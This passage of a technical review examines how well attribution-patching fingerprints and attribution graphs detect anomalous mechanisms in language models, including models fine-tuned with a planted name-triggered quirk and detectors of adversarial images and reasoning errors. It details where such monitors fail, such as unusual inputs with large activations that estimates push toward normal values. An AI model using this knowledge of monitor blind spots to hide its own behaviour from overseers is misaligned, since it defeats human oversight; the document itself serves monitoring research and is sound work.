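Different estimators can also give very different results for the same computation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied EAP-IG and relevance patching to six tasks and five models. On the same input, the two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36. When they built a circuit for one task with each method, the two circuits shared 23% of their combined components, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%. Changing the estimator therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. At a minimum, a monitor has to use the same estimator for trusted and live inputs, and a change in its output can't be treated as a direct observation of the mechanism.

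### Correcting the estimate with curvature

Zhang and Wang's paper, from June 2026, offers the clearest account so far of where the error comes from. They keep one more term of the Taylor expansion, so that the error is

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Φ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of δ if M is smooth enough along the path.

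H describes the curvature of everything downstream of the component, and the curvature of the neuron's own activation function is a poor substitute for it. Across three model families, the full curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the local curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

Computing all of H would be hopeless for a large model, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass supplies. The corrected estimate is

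Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ

In the query-key example, M = 20X², so the second derivative is 40 and the extra term is ½ × 9 × 40 = 180. The corrected estimate is −360 + 180 = −180, which is exact. In the saturation example, the correction adds −0.328 and the result is −0.394, still well short of −0.987. Splitting the path into several steps and correcting at each one is much more accurate, with five steps giving −0.994.

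Zhang and Wang tested whether gradients measure the pathway accurately in five model families, from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the full range of exact effects. The table shows the results for the name task and for completing factual statements.

| Model | Task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
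|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M | Facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

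The correction works well on names in most models but hardly at all on facts. On Pythia-410M's name task, one step doubled the error, because the replacement was so far from the original activation that the expansion overshot. Integrated gradients with ten points did about as well as the five-step correction wherever Zhang and Wang ran both. On Pythia-410M's name task, going from 10 to 35 points didn't reduce the error (17.3% and 18.5%, respectively), even though the method is exact in the limit. Some of the remaining error therefore probably comes from a mismatch between what the estimate and the exact measurement compute, rather than from approximation.

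Gradient estimates are much more accurate for the typical head than for the five most important ones. Median errors for heads were 4–7% before correction and about 1% after. Errors for the outputs of single neurons were also low without correction, at 4–6%. Neurons measured before their nonlinearity had errors of about 35%, and the residual stream (the running total that the layers add to) had errors of 42–45%. A developer who wants accurate fingerprints should therefore prefer small components and measure neurons after the nonlinearity.

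In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of a head that detects repeated names (layer 4, head 11). The head's exact effect is 0.765, which ranks seventh among the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

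which compares the size of the correction with the size of the estimate. For the head above, R is 1.32, so the correction is larger than the estimate itself. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those it flagged had errors that large. It did much better once they set aside components with very small activation changes or very small effects, with AUROCs above 0.97. In practice the score seems good enough to decide which entries of a fingerprint deserve a second look.

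### Correcting it with a few exact measurements

In October, the same two researchers and a third took a more empirical approach in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). They started from the observation that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error. Most of the errors had the same sign, and components that were wrong on one set of prompts tended to be wrong in the same way on another.

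Their method, Guided-AP, uses these patterns to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, it exactly patches a small representative sample of neurons, takes the median error, and adds it to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. The tests covered three layers each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, 64 of them for the sample. In Qwen3-32B, 256 neurons are 1% of a layer. The average error was 17–26% lower on Gemma-2-9B, 11–24% lower on Qwen3-14B and 14–18% lower on Qwen3-32B than when the same computing time was used only to check the largest estimates.

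On Gemma-2-9B, in a subset of the prompts, the summed error of plain attribution patching was only 1.4–1.8% of the summed effects, and Guided-AP's correction reduced it to 0.7–1.2%. These results are the best evidence that neuron-level fingerprints can be accurate on large models, although every prompt came with a proper contrasting prompt, which live traffic would lack.

To estimate effects across many prompts, the method learns each component's typical error from 50 groups of calibration prompts and subtracts it from later estimates. The researchers tested this on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by estimating each head's average effect over 100 new groups. The correction cut the error by 75–79% on factual statements but brought no clear gain on subject-verb agreement. On the name task, it raised Qwen2.5's error by 52%. The researchers link this failure to selection bias,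 since they had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and its error on those prompts wasn't typical.

### Whether a fingerprint needs to be accurate

A supporter of fingerprints can reply that most of this inaccuracy doesn't matter. A detector compares estimated fingerprints with other estimated fingerprints, so the estimates only have to be repeatable. If attribution patching always estimates the effect of head 11 in layer 4 at a quarter of its true size, a live input that doubles the true effect also doubles the estimate.

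For the Mahalanobis distance, this is a theorem. Suppose the estimated fingerprint is x̂ = Ax + b for every input, where x is the exact fingerprint, A is a fixed invertible matrix and b is a fixed vector. Then the trusted average becomes Aμ + b and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so

d̂² = (x − μ)ᵀAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹A(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) = d²

Overestimates, underestimates, flipped signs and even leakage between components don't change the anomaly scores, as long as these errors are the same on every input.

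Errors that vary from input to input make anomalies harder to detect. Suppose an anomaly raises one entry by three standard deviations, and the monitor scores inputs by that entry alone. With exact values, the AUROC is 0.98. Independent estimation noise as large as the entry's normal spread lowers it to 0.93, and noise twice as large lowers it to 0.83. Noise that shifts all entries together is less harmful, because a monitor that uses the covariance matrix treats that shift as normal variation and gives it little weight.

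Real errors seem to lie between these cases. Zhang and colleagues split their calibration prompts in half and compared each head's average error across the two halves. The correlations were 0.57–0.81, depending on the model and task. This only partly supports the repeatability argument, because a monitor scores one input at a time, and the error on one prompt varies much more than an average over a couple of dozen. Kramár and colleagues noticed that cancellation errors in particular depend on the exact pair of prompts and tend to average out over many, which doesn't help when scoring a single input.

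The comparison also stays within one task, which matters because the error can differ between tasks. In Zhang and Wang's table, the error on the top heads of Llama-3.1-8B is 20% for names and 53% for facts. If the trusted set and the live traffic both consist of, say, yes-or-no questions in a fixed format, I expect most of the bias to cancel.

 

A general assistant is a harder case, because a change of topic alone could change the bias.

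The argument fails most clearly when an unfamiliar input lies where the linear estimate is worst. In the logistic example, suppose the replacement value is the average trusted activation, 0. Trusted activations range from −0.2 to 0.2, so both the exact and the estimated contributions stay within about 0.05 of zero. If an unfamiliar live input raises the activation to 8, the exact effect of patching is −0.50, about ten times the size of the largest trusted contribution. The estimate is −0.003, near the middle of the trusted range, so the monitor misses the change, although a detector that reads the activation directly would register the jump from about 0 to 8.

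False alarms can arise the same way. If trusted activations are near 3, the exact effect is about −0.453 and the estimate is about −0.136. For a live input with an activation of 5, the exact effect is almost the same (−0.493), but the estimate is −0.033, about a quarter of its usual value.

Such cases may be common among anomalies, because unusual inputs tend to have activations far from the trusted average, which makes δ large. Doubling δ doubles the estimate but quadruples the leading error term. Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large activations, and one Pythia-1B run with unusually large activation changes had a median error of 42.6%. A wrong estimate can still trigger a flag if it is wrong in an unusual way. But saturation pushes estimates toward zero, which is normal for components that usually do little, so unusual activity in those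 components may go unflagged.

The reliability score R might catch some of these cases. In the missed example, R is about 4.0, compared with 0.01 for a trusted activation of 0.2. A monitor could use patching to measure such entries exactly, or treat an unusual R as suspicious in itself. The curvature correction alone wouldn't be enough, since it only changes the estimate from −0.003 to −0.013.

### The experiment that would settle it

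Zhang and Wang, and later Zhang and colleagues, measured how well estimates match exact patching, which doesn't directly show how well a monitor would work. A direct test would compare detection accuracy with exact and estimated fingerprints on the same inputs. An experimenter could take a model with a planted anomaly, such as the models that Johnston and colleagues trained to answer differently for Alice-like and Bob-like names, and compute both fingerprints for every trusted and test input. Both should use the same components, replacement values and anomaly score, so that only the approximation differs. For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, 2,000 inputs would take about two million patched runs. A research group could do this once as an experiment, although no operator could do it on live traffic.

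If exact fingerprints had a clearly higher AUROC, approximation error would be hiding anomalies, and the corrections above would be worth the extra computation. If the two did equally well, the errors would be repeatable enough for monitoring, and more accurate estimates would help little. If both did badly, the fingerprints themselves would be the problem. If the estimates did better, that would suggest that the gradient carries a useful signal other than the contribution it is supposed to measure. The experimenter should also report results separately for anomalies with activations near the trusted average and those with activations far from it, because an overall AUROC could hide a failure on the distant ones.

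## Whether component fingerprints detect more than activations do

Component fingerprints did no better on average than activations in the most direct test so far, in which EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, ran both kinds of detector on the same models. Fingerprints did far better on one dataset. Nobody has measured whether the two kinds of detector catch different inputs. The first experiments, described in a 2024 EleutherAI research update, used Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Johnston and colleagues, working on the same project, added Llama 3.1 8B in their 2025 paper.

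### Models with a planted quirk

In December 2023 EleutherAI introduced "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a consistent but faulty rule for Bob. It made them by fine-tuning a language model on yes-or-no questions about what Alice or Bob thinks, such as whether Alice thinks a certain city has more than a million people.

Bob is often right. If he judged a proposed sum only by its last digit, for example, he would accept every correct sum and disagree with Alice only about wrong sums that end in the right digit. On all other sums, they would give the same answer for different reasons, which is the case mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for. EleutherAI therefore reports AUROC separately for questions on which Alice and Bob agree.

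The first version of the task was too easy because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score from the name alone. A simple detector averaged 0.95. The team then chose 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts use four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts use twelve others from each group, so an unfamiliar name no longer signals an anomaly. With the added names, detection from Mistral's activations got worse or stayed the same on every dataset except modular addition.

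Because the trusted questions are easy and the test questions are hard, normal test inputs also differ from trusted ones. Mistral's activations show this difference on the population questions, where questions about smaller populations count as harder. At layer 16, the direction in which activations vary most separates Alice-like from Bob-like prompts, and the next direction separates easy questions from hard ones. A good detector has to flag movement along the first direction but not the second, without having seen examples of either.

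The published averages draw on up to ten datasets. Five are arithmetic (addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring). The others cover city populations, which hemisphere a city is in, science questions, sentiment, and natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another).

### What the detectors measured

The baseline detectors use the residual stream, a vector of 4,096 numbers at each layer. The attribution detectors use the fingerprints, which have one entry per attention head. Mistral has 32 heads per layer, so a layer's fingerprint is far shorter than its activation vector. In most versions, the researchers replaced a head's whole output with its average. In another, they did this separately for each of the ten directions in which activations vary most.

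Probe shift applies attribution to an intermediate point in the network. The researchers train a linear probe at some layer to predict the model's answer on trusted inputs, then estimate how much replacing each earlier component would change the probe's prediction. In the 2024 version, they record the difference between that effect and the effect on the model's output. The idea is presumably that a component that changes the answer without changing the probe's prediction is acting through a route that normal inputs don't use.

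For Llama, the team also tried sparse autoencoder features, which are learned through sparse dictionary learning. One score counts the features active on an input that never activated on any trusted input. Another detector passed the activations through a normalising flow, a learned, reversible transformation that gives them a simpler distribution. Both methods re-describe the activations rather than estimate contributions.

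The table gives the average AUROC that Johnston and colleagues found in the online setting.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Head attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Head attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
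| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |

Attribution has a small lead on Mistral only because the two averages cover different datasets. Its 0.850 is an average over ten datasets, while the 0.846 for activations covers nine and leaves out squaring, on which attribution scored 0.966. On the nine datasets they share, attribution averaged 0.837 and activations 0.846.

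The Llama averages include three datasets (natural language inference, science questions and hemispheres) on which Llama hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was little to detect. Without them, the ranking stays the same: activations score 0.857 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.843 with the local outlier factor, and attribution scores 0.829 with the local outlier factor.

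On Mistral, the 2024 update gives 0.871 for activations with Mahalanobis distance and 0.852 for the best version of head attribution. The 2025 activation figure for the same model, features and scoring rule is 0.816. This difference of 0.055 is larger than any gap between attribution and activations in the 2025 Mistral results, so a lead of one or two hundredths means very little.

Activations had a clearer advantage in the offline setting. The best offline score is based on directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted inputs do. In EleutherAI's 2024 results, it reached 0.936 with activations, 0.840 with head attribution and 0.864 with probe shift.

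In a summary on the forum LessWrong, EleutherAI concluded that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. The averages seem to support this conclusion.

### Where attribution did better

On six of the nine Mistral datasets in the 2024 update, activations with Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988, which left attribution little room to score higher. The other three datasets are more informative for comparing the two. The attribution column below uses the version with the highest overall average.

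| Dataset | Activations | Head attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 0.568 | 0.939 |
| Science questions | 0.595 | 0.733 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.552 |

The result for natural language inference is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of scoring rule, because every version of head attribution whose scores EleutherAI combined across layers reached at least 0.88 on this dataset. Attribution also beat activations on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, scoring 0.947 against 0.565. This is the best evidence in either study that a fingerprint can reveal a change of mechanism that a standard activation-based detector misses.

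The activations still contained some of the signal. In Johnston and colleagues' results, Mahalanobis distance at layer 25 alone scored 0.726 on this dataset, and in the 2024 update the offline detector scored 0.814 with activations. Attribution scored much higher offline, at 0.960.

Llama's sentiment questions were a second exception. Probe shift scored 0.741 there and head attribution 0.659, while the two activation-based detectors scored 0.488 and 0.541. But on Mistral's sentiment questions the order was reversed, and some versions of attribution did worse than guessing. The exceptions therefore don't support a rule such as using attribution for language tasks and activations for arithmetic. An operator without labelled anomalies could not tell which detector to trust on a new kind of input.

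Looking only at the datasets where activations did badly also makes attribution look better than it is. On the six datasets where activations were nearly perfect, the same version of attribution averaged 0.888. Replacing activations with fingerprints would have improved detection a lot on one dataset and made it somewhat worse on most of the others. A monitor that used both would be more attractive if it could keep the strengths of each.

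### Whether the two signals are independent

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors by training each one on a particular dataset at a particular layer and recording its AUROC. Across these pairs of dataset and layer, the two activation-based detectors' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.99 between activations with Mahalanobis distance and the sparse autoencoder count, but only 0.60 between activations with Mahalanobis distance and attribution with the local outlier factor.

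The lower correlation suggests that different things make a dataset easy for the two kinds of detector. Johnston and colleagues also found a number of cases where activations did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better, but far fewer of the reverse.

The 0.60 correlation compares the detectors' performance across whole datasets, so it doesn't measure how often they flag the same inputs. Suppose two detectors each catch 90 of 100 anomalies on one dataset and 60 of 100 on another. Their performance is perfectly correlated across the two datasets, whether or not they miss the same anomalies. On the first dataset, running both would catch 90 anomalies if they miss the same ten, but all 100 if they miss none in common.

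To find out whether attribution is worth running as a second check, someone would have to correlate the two detectors' anomaly scores across normal inputs and, separately, across anomalous ones. Neither study reports these correlations, though anyone who still has the scores could easily calculate them.

EleutherAI tried combining activations and contributions on Mistral. Joining them into one long vector gave an average of 0.850, and averaging their separate anomaly scores gave 0.843. Both are below the 0.871 for activations alone. Johnston and colleagues also report no gain from simple combination.

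Both attempts were crude, so they don't rule out a useful combination. When 32 contributions join 4,096 activations in one vector, the activations can easily outweigh them. On natural language inference, the joined vector scored 0.468, worse than either part alone. On addition, science questions and natural language inference, the averaged score had almost exactly the same AUROC as attribution alone, possibly because attribution scores were larger numbers and dominated the average. For addition, both had an AUROC of 0.993, while activations scored 1.000. A fairer attempt would first convert each score to a percentile of its values on trusted inputs, then flag an input when either percentile is extreme.

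### Adversarial images and a missing edge

EleutherAI also tried the detectors on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. On a standard classifier, Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer, while attribution's accuracy varied widely between layers. On a robust classifier, trained to resist such images, activations did no better than chance and attribution did marginally better, at a fairly steady level across layers. This resembles the language model results, where attribution also had a slight advantage when activations failed. But the test was exploratory, and attribution's results on the robust classifier were too close to chance to be useful to an operator.

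The researchers also looked for the part of Mistral that switches between the two characters. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and used edge attribution patching to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the change in behaviour. The connection from the layer 30 MLP to the layer 31 MLP appeared to play a large role on several datasets. The method can't serve as a detector because it needs known examples of the anomaly.

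A fingerprint made only of attention heads has no entry for this edge. A change there might still show up indirectly, because the effects of earlier heads pass through those MLPs on their way to the output, but it would be spread over many entries. The edge's importance is a gradient estimate, and such estimates can be inaccurate for whole MLP layers, so it should be confirmed with exact patching before anyone relies on it.

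### Why the fingerprints did no better

EleutherAI may have chosen the wrong components. If so, fingerprints that include MLP layers or edges should detect more, and the edge between layers 30 and 31 is a good reason to try them. Dividing each head's output into ten directions barely changed the average (0.852 against 0.849), but this only divides the same heads more finely, so it is weak evidence about MLPs.

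EleutherAI also suggested that the model might compute both Alice's and Bob's answers on every prompt and choose between them at the end. Much the same learned features would then be active in both modes, but their effects on the output would differ. A fingerprint of feature contributions could show this difference, which a record of active features might miss. The sparse autoencoder tests used only the features' activations, so they did not test this idea.

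Poor scoring rules are a second candidate. If they are to blame, the same fingerprints should separate normal from anomalous inputs under a better rule. There are signs of this:

- On Llama, switching from Mahalanobis distance to the local outlier factor raised attribution's average from 0.639 to 0.730.
- On Llama's sentiment questions, Mahalanobis distance on fingerprints scored 0.809 at layer 31 alone but 0.322 when the detector combined all layers.
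- On Mistral's population questions, a two-dimensional map of the layer 1 fingerprints clearly separated the anomalous inputs, which formed an odd shape with two spikes.

However, an operator couldn't have known in advance to pick layer 31, and the researchers included the test inputs when they drew the map. The offline results also count against this explanation, because access to the whole test batch raised the best activation score on Mistral from 0.871 to 0.936 but didn't improve head attribution. Better scoring would probably help fingerprints somewhat but not close the gap.

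The results don't show label imbalance hurting attribution fingerprints more than activations. It should be especially bad for fingerprints that measure a push toward "Yes", because a head that supports the correct answer might contribute +2 when that answer is "Yes" and −2 when it is "No", so a normal "No" would look strange. The trouble should arise mainly on the science and population datasets, where the usual answer flips between easy and hard questions. But leaving out both raises Mistral's 2024 average from 0.871 to 0.892 for activations and, on the same datasets, from 0.839 to 0.860 for attribution, so the gap stays at 0.03.

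A weakly learned quirk would make every detector do badly wherever the name has little effect on the answer, and this explains part of Llama's low average. It doesn't explain the results on the population questions, where Llama behaved differently for the two groups of names but no online detector with its layers combined scored above 0.581. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls Llama "unambiguously quirky" on the datasets where detection was hard, and concludes that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that the methods tested wouldn't reliably catch. A weak quirk also can't explain why fingerprints trailed activations, since both were tested on the same models.

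Approximation error may also have contributed. Both studies used attribution patching, and Zhang and colleagues stress that its estimates can be far off. Comparing the approximate fingerprints with exact ones, as proposed above, would show how much this error mattered.

The explanation that fits best is that the activations already carried the signal. If so, an activation-based detector should do well whenever the two groups of prompts produce clearly different activations, and attribution should have something to add mainly when they don't. Johnston and colleagues measured the separation at each layer as

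S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ)

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two groups of test prompts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test activations. When S was below 0.01, no detector that used activations with Mahalanobis distance did well. When it was above 0.1, few did badly, with the science questions as the main exception. EleutherAI found that Llama's activations had less separation than Mistral's, which matches its lower scores.

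This explanation also raises a doubt about the test. To follow the quirk, a model has to work out which group a name belongs to, so its activations contain that information. A detector can use it to flag Bob-like prompts whether or not the model goes on to use Bob's rule. Modular addition on Mistral looks like an example. The name had little effect on the model's answers, yet activations identified the Bob-like prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 in the 2024 update. Attribution with the local outlier factor scored 0.885. If the model really was answering both groups in the same way, an ideal detector of mechanisms would have scored about 0.5, so the higher score for activations is not evidence that they detect mechanisms better.

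Tests on quirky models therefore probably favour activations over component fingerprints. A fairer test would use anomalies that don't depend on an obvious cue in the prompt, or would compare Bob-like prompts where the model followed Bob's rule with those where it didn't. Johnston and colleagues call the planted behaviours quite artificial and warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance.

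No direct replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest later work is by Keenan and colleagues, who ran functional attribution on EleutherAI's quirky models and report that it separated inputs both by the model's answer and by the character's underlying mechanism. But their main language model comparisons test that method against activation-based detectors on other backdoors and don't include attention-head fingerprints. EleutherAI set aside its own work on anomaly detection after the Llama results, saying it might return with a substantially new approach.

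## Whether the shape of the computation reveals errors and attacks

A detector trained on labelled examples can use the shape of a computation to detect attacks on image classifiers and mistakes in a language model's arithmetic. There is much less evidence that shape can be used to detect a mechanism nobody has labelled. The shape is the path a decision took through the network, or a graph of which parts influenced which. It could be useful for monitoring because the connections between parts can change while the list of contributions stays the same.

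### Paths through an image classifier

The idea predates the language-model detectors. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, used it to detect adversarial images. Their method starts at the neuron for the predicted class, whose value is a sum of products. Each product is an earlier neuron's value times the weight of the connection between the two neurons. The method ranks the products and keeps the smallest set that adds up to at least a share θ of the total. It marks the earlier neurons in that set as important, then repeats the step for each of them, layer by layer, back to the image.

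*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) develops the same idea into a faster system. In its example, an output neuron has a value of 0.46 and θ = 0.6, so the products kept must add up to at least 0.276. The two largest add up to 0.3, so the tracing continues from only two neurons.

The result is a list of yes-or-no entries, which makes paths easy to merge. A connection belongs to the stored path for "dog" if it lies on the path of any training image that the network correctly labelled "dog". The score of a new image is the share of its own path S that lies inside the stored path for its predicted class:

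J = |S ∩ S_class| / |S|

If an image's path has 1,000 connections and 900 of them are in the class path, J is 0.9. Connections outside the class path lower J, but missing ones don't. J is still 1 for an image that uses only half of the usual connections and no others, or for one that combines pieces of several training paths in a way no training image did.

On LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, nearly all normal test images scored 1 and most adversarial images scored lower. For larger networks, Qiu and colleagues computed J separately for each layer. They also traced a second path, from the class the network ranked second. For an adversarial image, the second-ranked class is often the true one, so the second path fits that class better than it does for a normal image.

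A weighted sum of these scores gave AUROCs of 0.92–0.95 on LeNet, depending on the attack. On ImageNet photographs, AUROCs were mostly 0.85–0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88–0.89 for the deeper ResNet-50, with one attack at 0.82. The researchers learned the weights from a tenth of the adversarial images and tested on the rest.

Ptolemy's most accurate version reached 0.94 on AlexNet with θ = 0.5. A θ of 0.1 left out too many neurons and lowered the figure to 0.86. A θ of 0.9 lowered it to 0.91, because the paths of different classes began to overlap.

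One version of Ptolemy keeps the neurons with large activations in each layer instead of tracing contributions backward, which makes it an activation-based detector. On AlexNet, it scored 0.03 below the 2019 method, while the versions that trace contributions scored up to 0.02 above it. Tracing therefore added at most about 0.05, a modest gain that fits with EleutherAI's finding that contributions had no consistent advantage over activations. Most of the signal was near the output, since tracing through only the last three of AlexNet's eight layers was about as accurate as tracing through all of them.

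### Graphs built from activations and weights

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, April 2026) introduced a detector that uses a richer record, the inference provenance graph. The software saves a classifier's activations while it runs. Each neuron or channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) becomes a node if its activation exceeds a threshold, and the node stores the activation's mean, size and sparsity. An edge joins two nodes if one feeds into the other, and it stores the connection's trained weight. A graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, uses the graph to estimate the probability that the input is an attack.

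These edges don't measure causal effects. Their weights are the same for every input, so two graphs can differ only in which nodes are active and how strongly. NeuroTrace is in effect an activation-based detector that also receives information about the network's connections. That information may help, but Ben Hmida and Khan didn't test the detector without it and compared it only with another graph-based method.

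Their main tests used a classifier of small colour images and six attacks. Three of the attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model's internals, and three are black-box. The table gives the share of attacked images the detector caught at a 1% false positive rate. For the last column, the detector trained only on black-box attacks when tested on white-box ones, and vice versa.

| Test attack | Type | Trained on the same attack | Trained on the other type |
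|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | 91.0% | 100% |
| PGD | White-box | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| APGD | White-box | 89.0% | 100% |
| Square | Black-box | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| SPSA | Black-box | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| SIA | Black-box | 99.0% | 100% |

A detector trained on a mixture of all six attacks caught every attacked image at the same false positive rate. In four of the six rows, the results look better across attack types than within an attack, which is odd, though small samples may explain it. The figures in the last column are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 attacked and 30 normal images per test. With 30 normal images, a 1% false positive rate can only mean that the detector flagged none of them, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

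The attacks were also strong, able to change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large might be detectable from the pixels alone, without looking inside the classifier. NeuroTrace also separated attacks from normal inputs perfectly on two malware classifiers, but it was tested on only one kind of attack for each.

### Attribution graphs for language models

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built graphs for language models in which the edges do estimate influence. They first trained a transcoder, a network that takes the input of an MLP layer and imitates the layer's output with a small number of active features. They then substituted the transcoder for the MLPs to get a replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement, with 10 million features, predicted the same next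 token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy. At each layer and position, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as an error term. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output, and the input to each feature is a plain sum over earlier nodes. The influence of feature s on feature t is

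A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up the weights along all the fixed routes between the two. If s has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.0 to the input of t. If another feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2, it subtracts 0.6, and the total is 0.4.

An attribution graph contains these edges, with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. For example, a model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The main paths in the graph run from each of the last three words to features for that word's first letter, and then to "DAG". Pruning can remove about nine tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

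Because the corrected copy is linear between features, its edges don't have the curvature error that affects attribution patching. But the copy may respond to a change differently from the real model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing features in the real model and measuring the effect on later features. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. One layer after a change, the copy's responses were reasonably close to the real model's, but they diverged considerably over later layers.

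### Mistakes in written reasoning

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, turned attribution graphs into fingerprints. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems step by step and built a graph at the last token of each step. After pruning, they summarised each graph with three groups of numbers:

- Global statistics, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token.
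- Node statistics, such as the average and maximum activation, the influence of features and error terms, and the number of active features in each layer.
- Topological statistics, such as the density of edges, the presence of hubs and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

This fingerprint leaves out which features were active. In the two-pathway model from earlier, a switch from a to b swaps the two contributions, but the number of contributing parts, their average and their maximum stay the same. This kind of fingerprint would miss the switch unless a and b were in different layers.

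There is a good reason to leave out the features' identities, though, because a monitor that compared exact lists of features could find something new in almost every normal input. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve.

The tasks were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. A larger language model labelled each step as correct or incorrect, and for the first two tasks the researchers kept only labels that an automatic check confirmed. A classifier made of many small decision trees then learned to recognise the incorrect steps. The table compares its AUROC with those of the best baselines. The last column gives the share of correct steps that the graph-based classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the errors.

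| Task | Graph fingerprint | Best score from output probabilities | Best score from activations | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.536 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.694 | 37% |
| Word problems | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.565 | 80% |

Graphs did much better than activations here, but the activation baselines were weak. The linear probes used activations averaged over the whole step, and on two of the three tasks they did best at layer 0, which contains only the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a classifier on the transcoder's feature activations alone, which would show how much the graph adds.

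They removed each group of numbers separately on the arithmetic task. The AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.909 without the topological statistics, to 0.896 without the global statistics, and to 0.883 without the node statistics. The shape of the graph in the strict sense therefore mattered least. A detector may still need the graph, because the influence scores among the node statistics depend on its edges.

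The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.570 on word problems, and after training on Boolean expressions it scored 0.444, worse than guessing. The best transfer, from Boolean expressions to arithmetic, scored 0.696. A score based on output probabilities reached 0.765 without any training on labelled errors. When the classifier was trained on all three tasks together, it scored 0.652, 0.905 and 0.706, so a single classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has examples of each.

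Two interventions tested whether the graphs identified the causes of errors. On 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied the result by 7 too early. The classifier flagged that step, and the researchers traced the problem to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, they strengthened a multiplication feature and corrected −42 to −41. Each case is convincing, but two hand-picked examples can't establish how often a flagged graph identifies the cause of an error.

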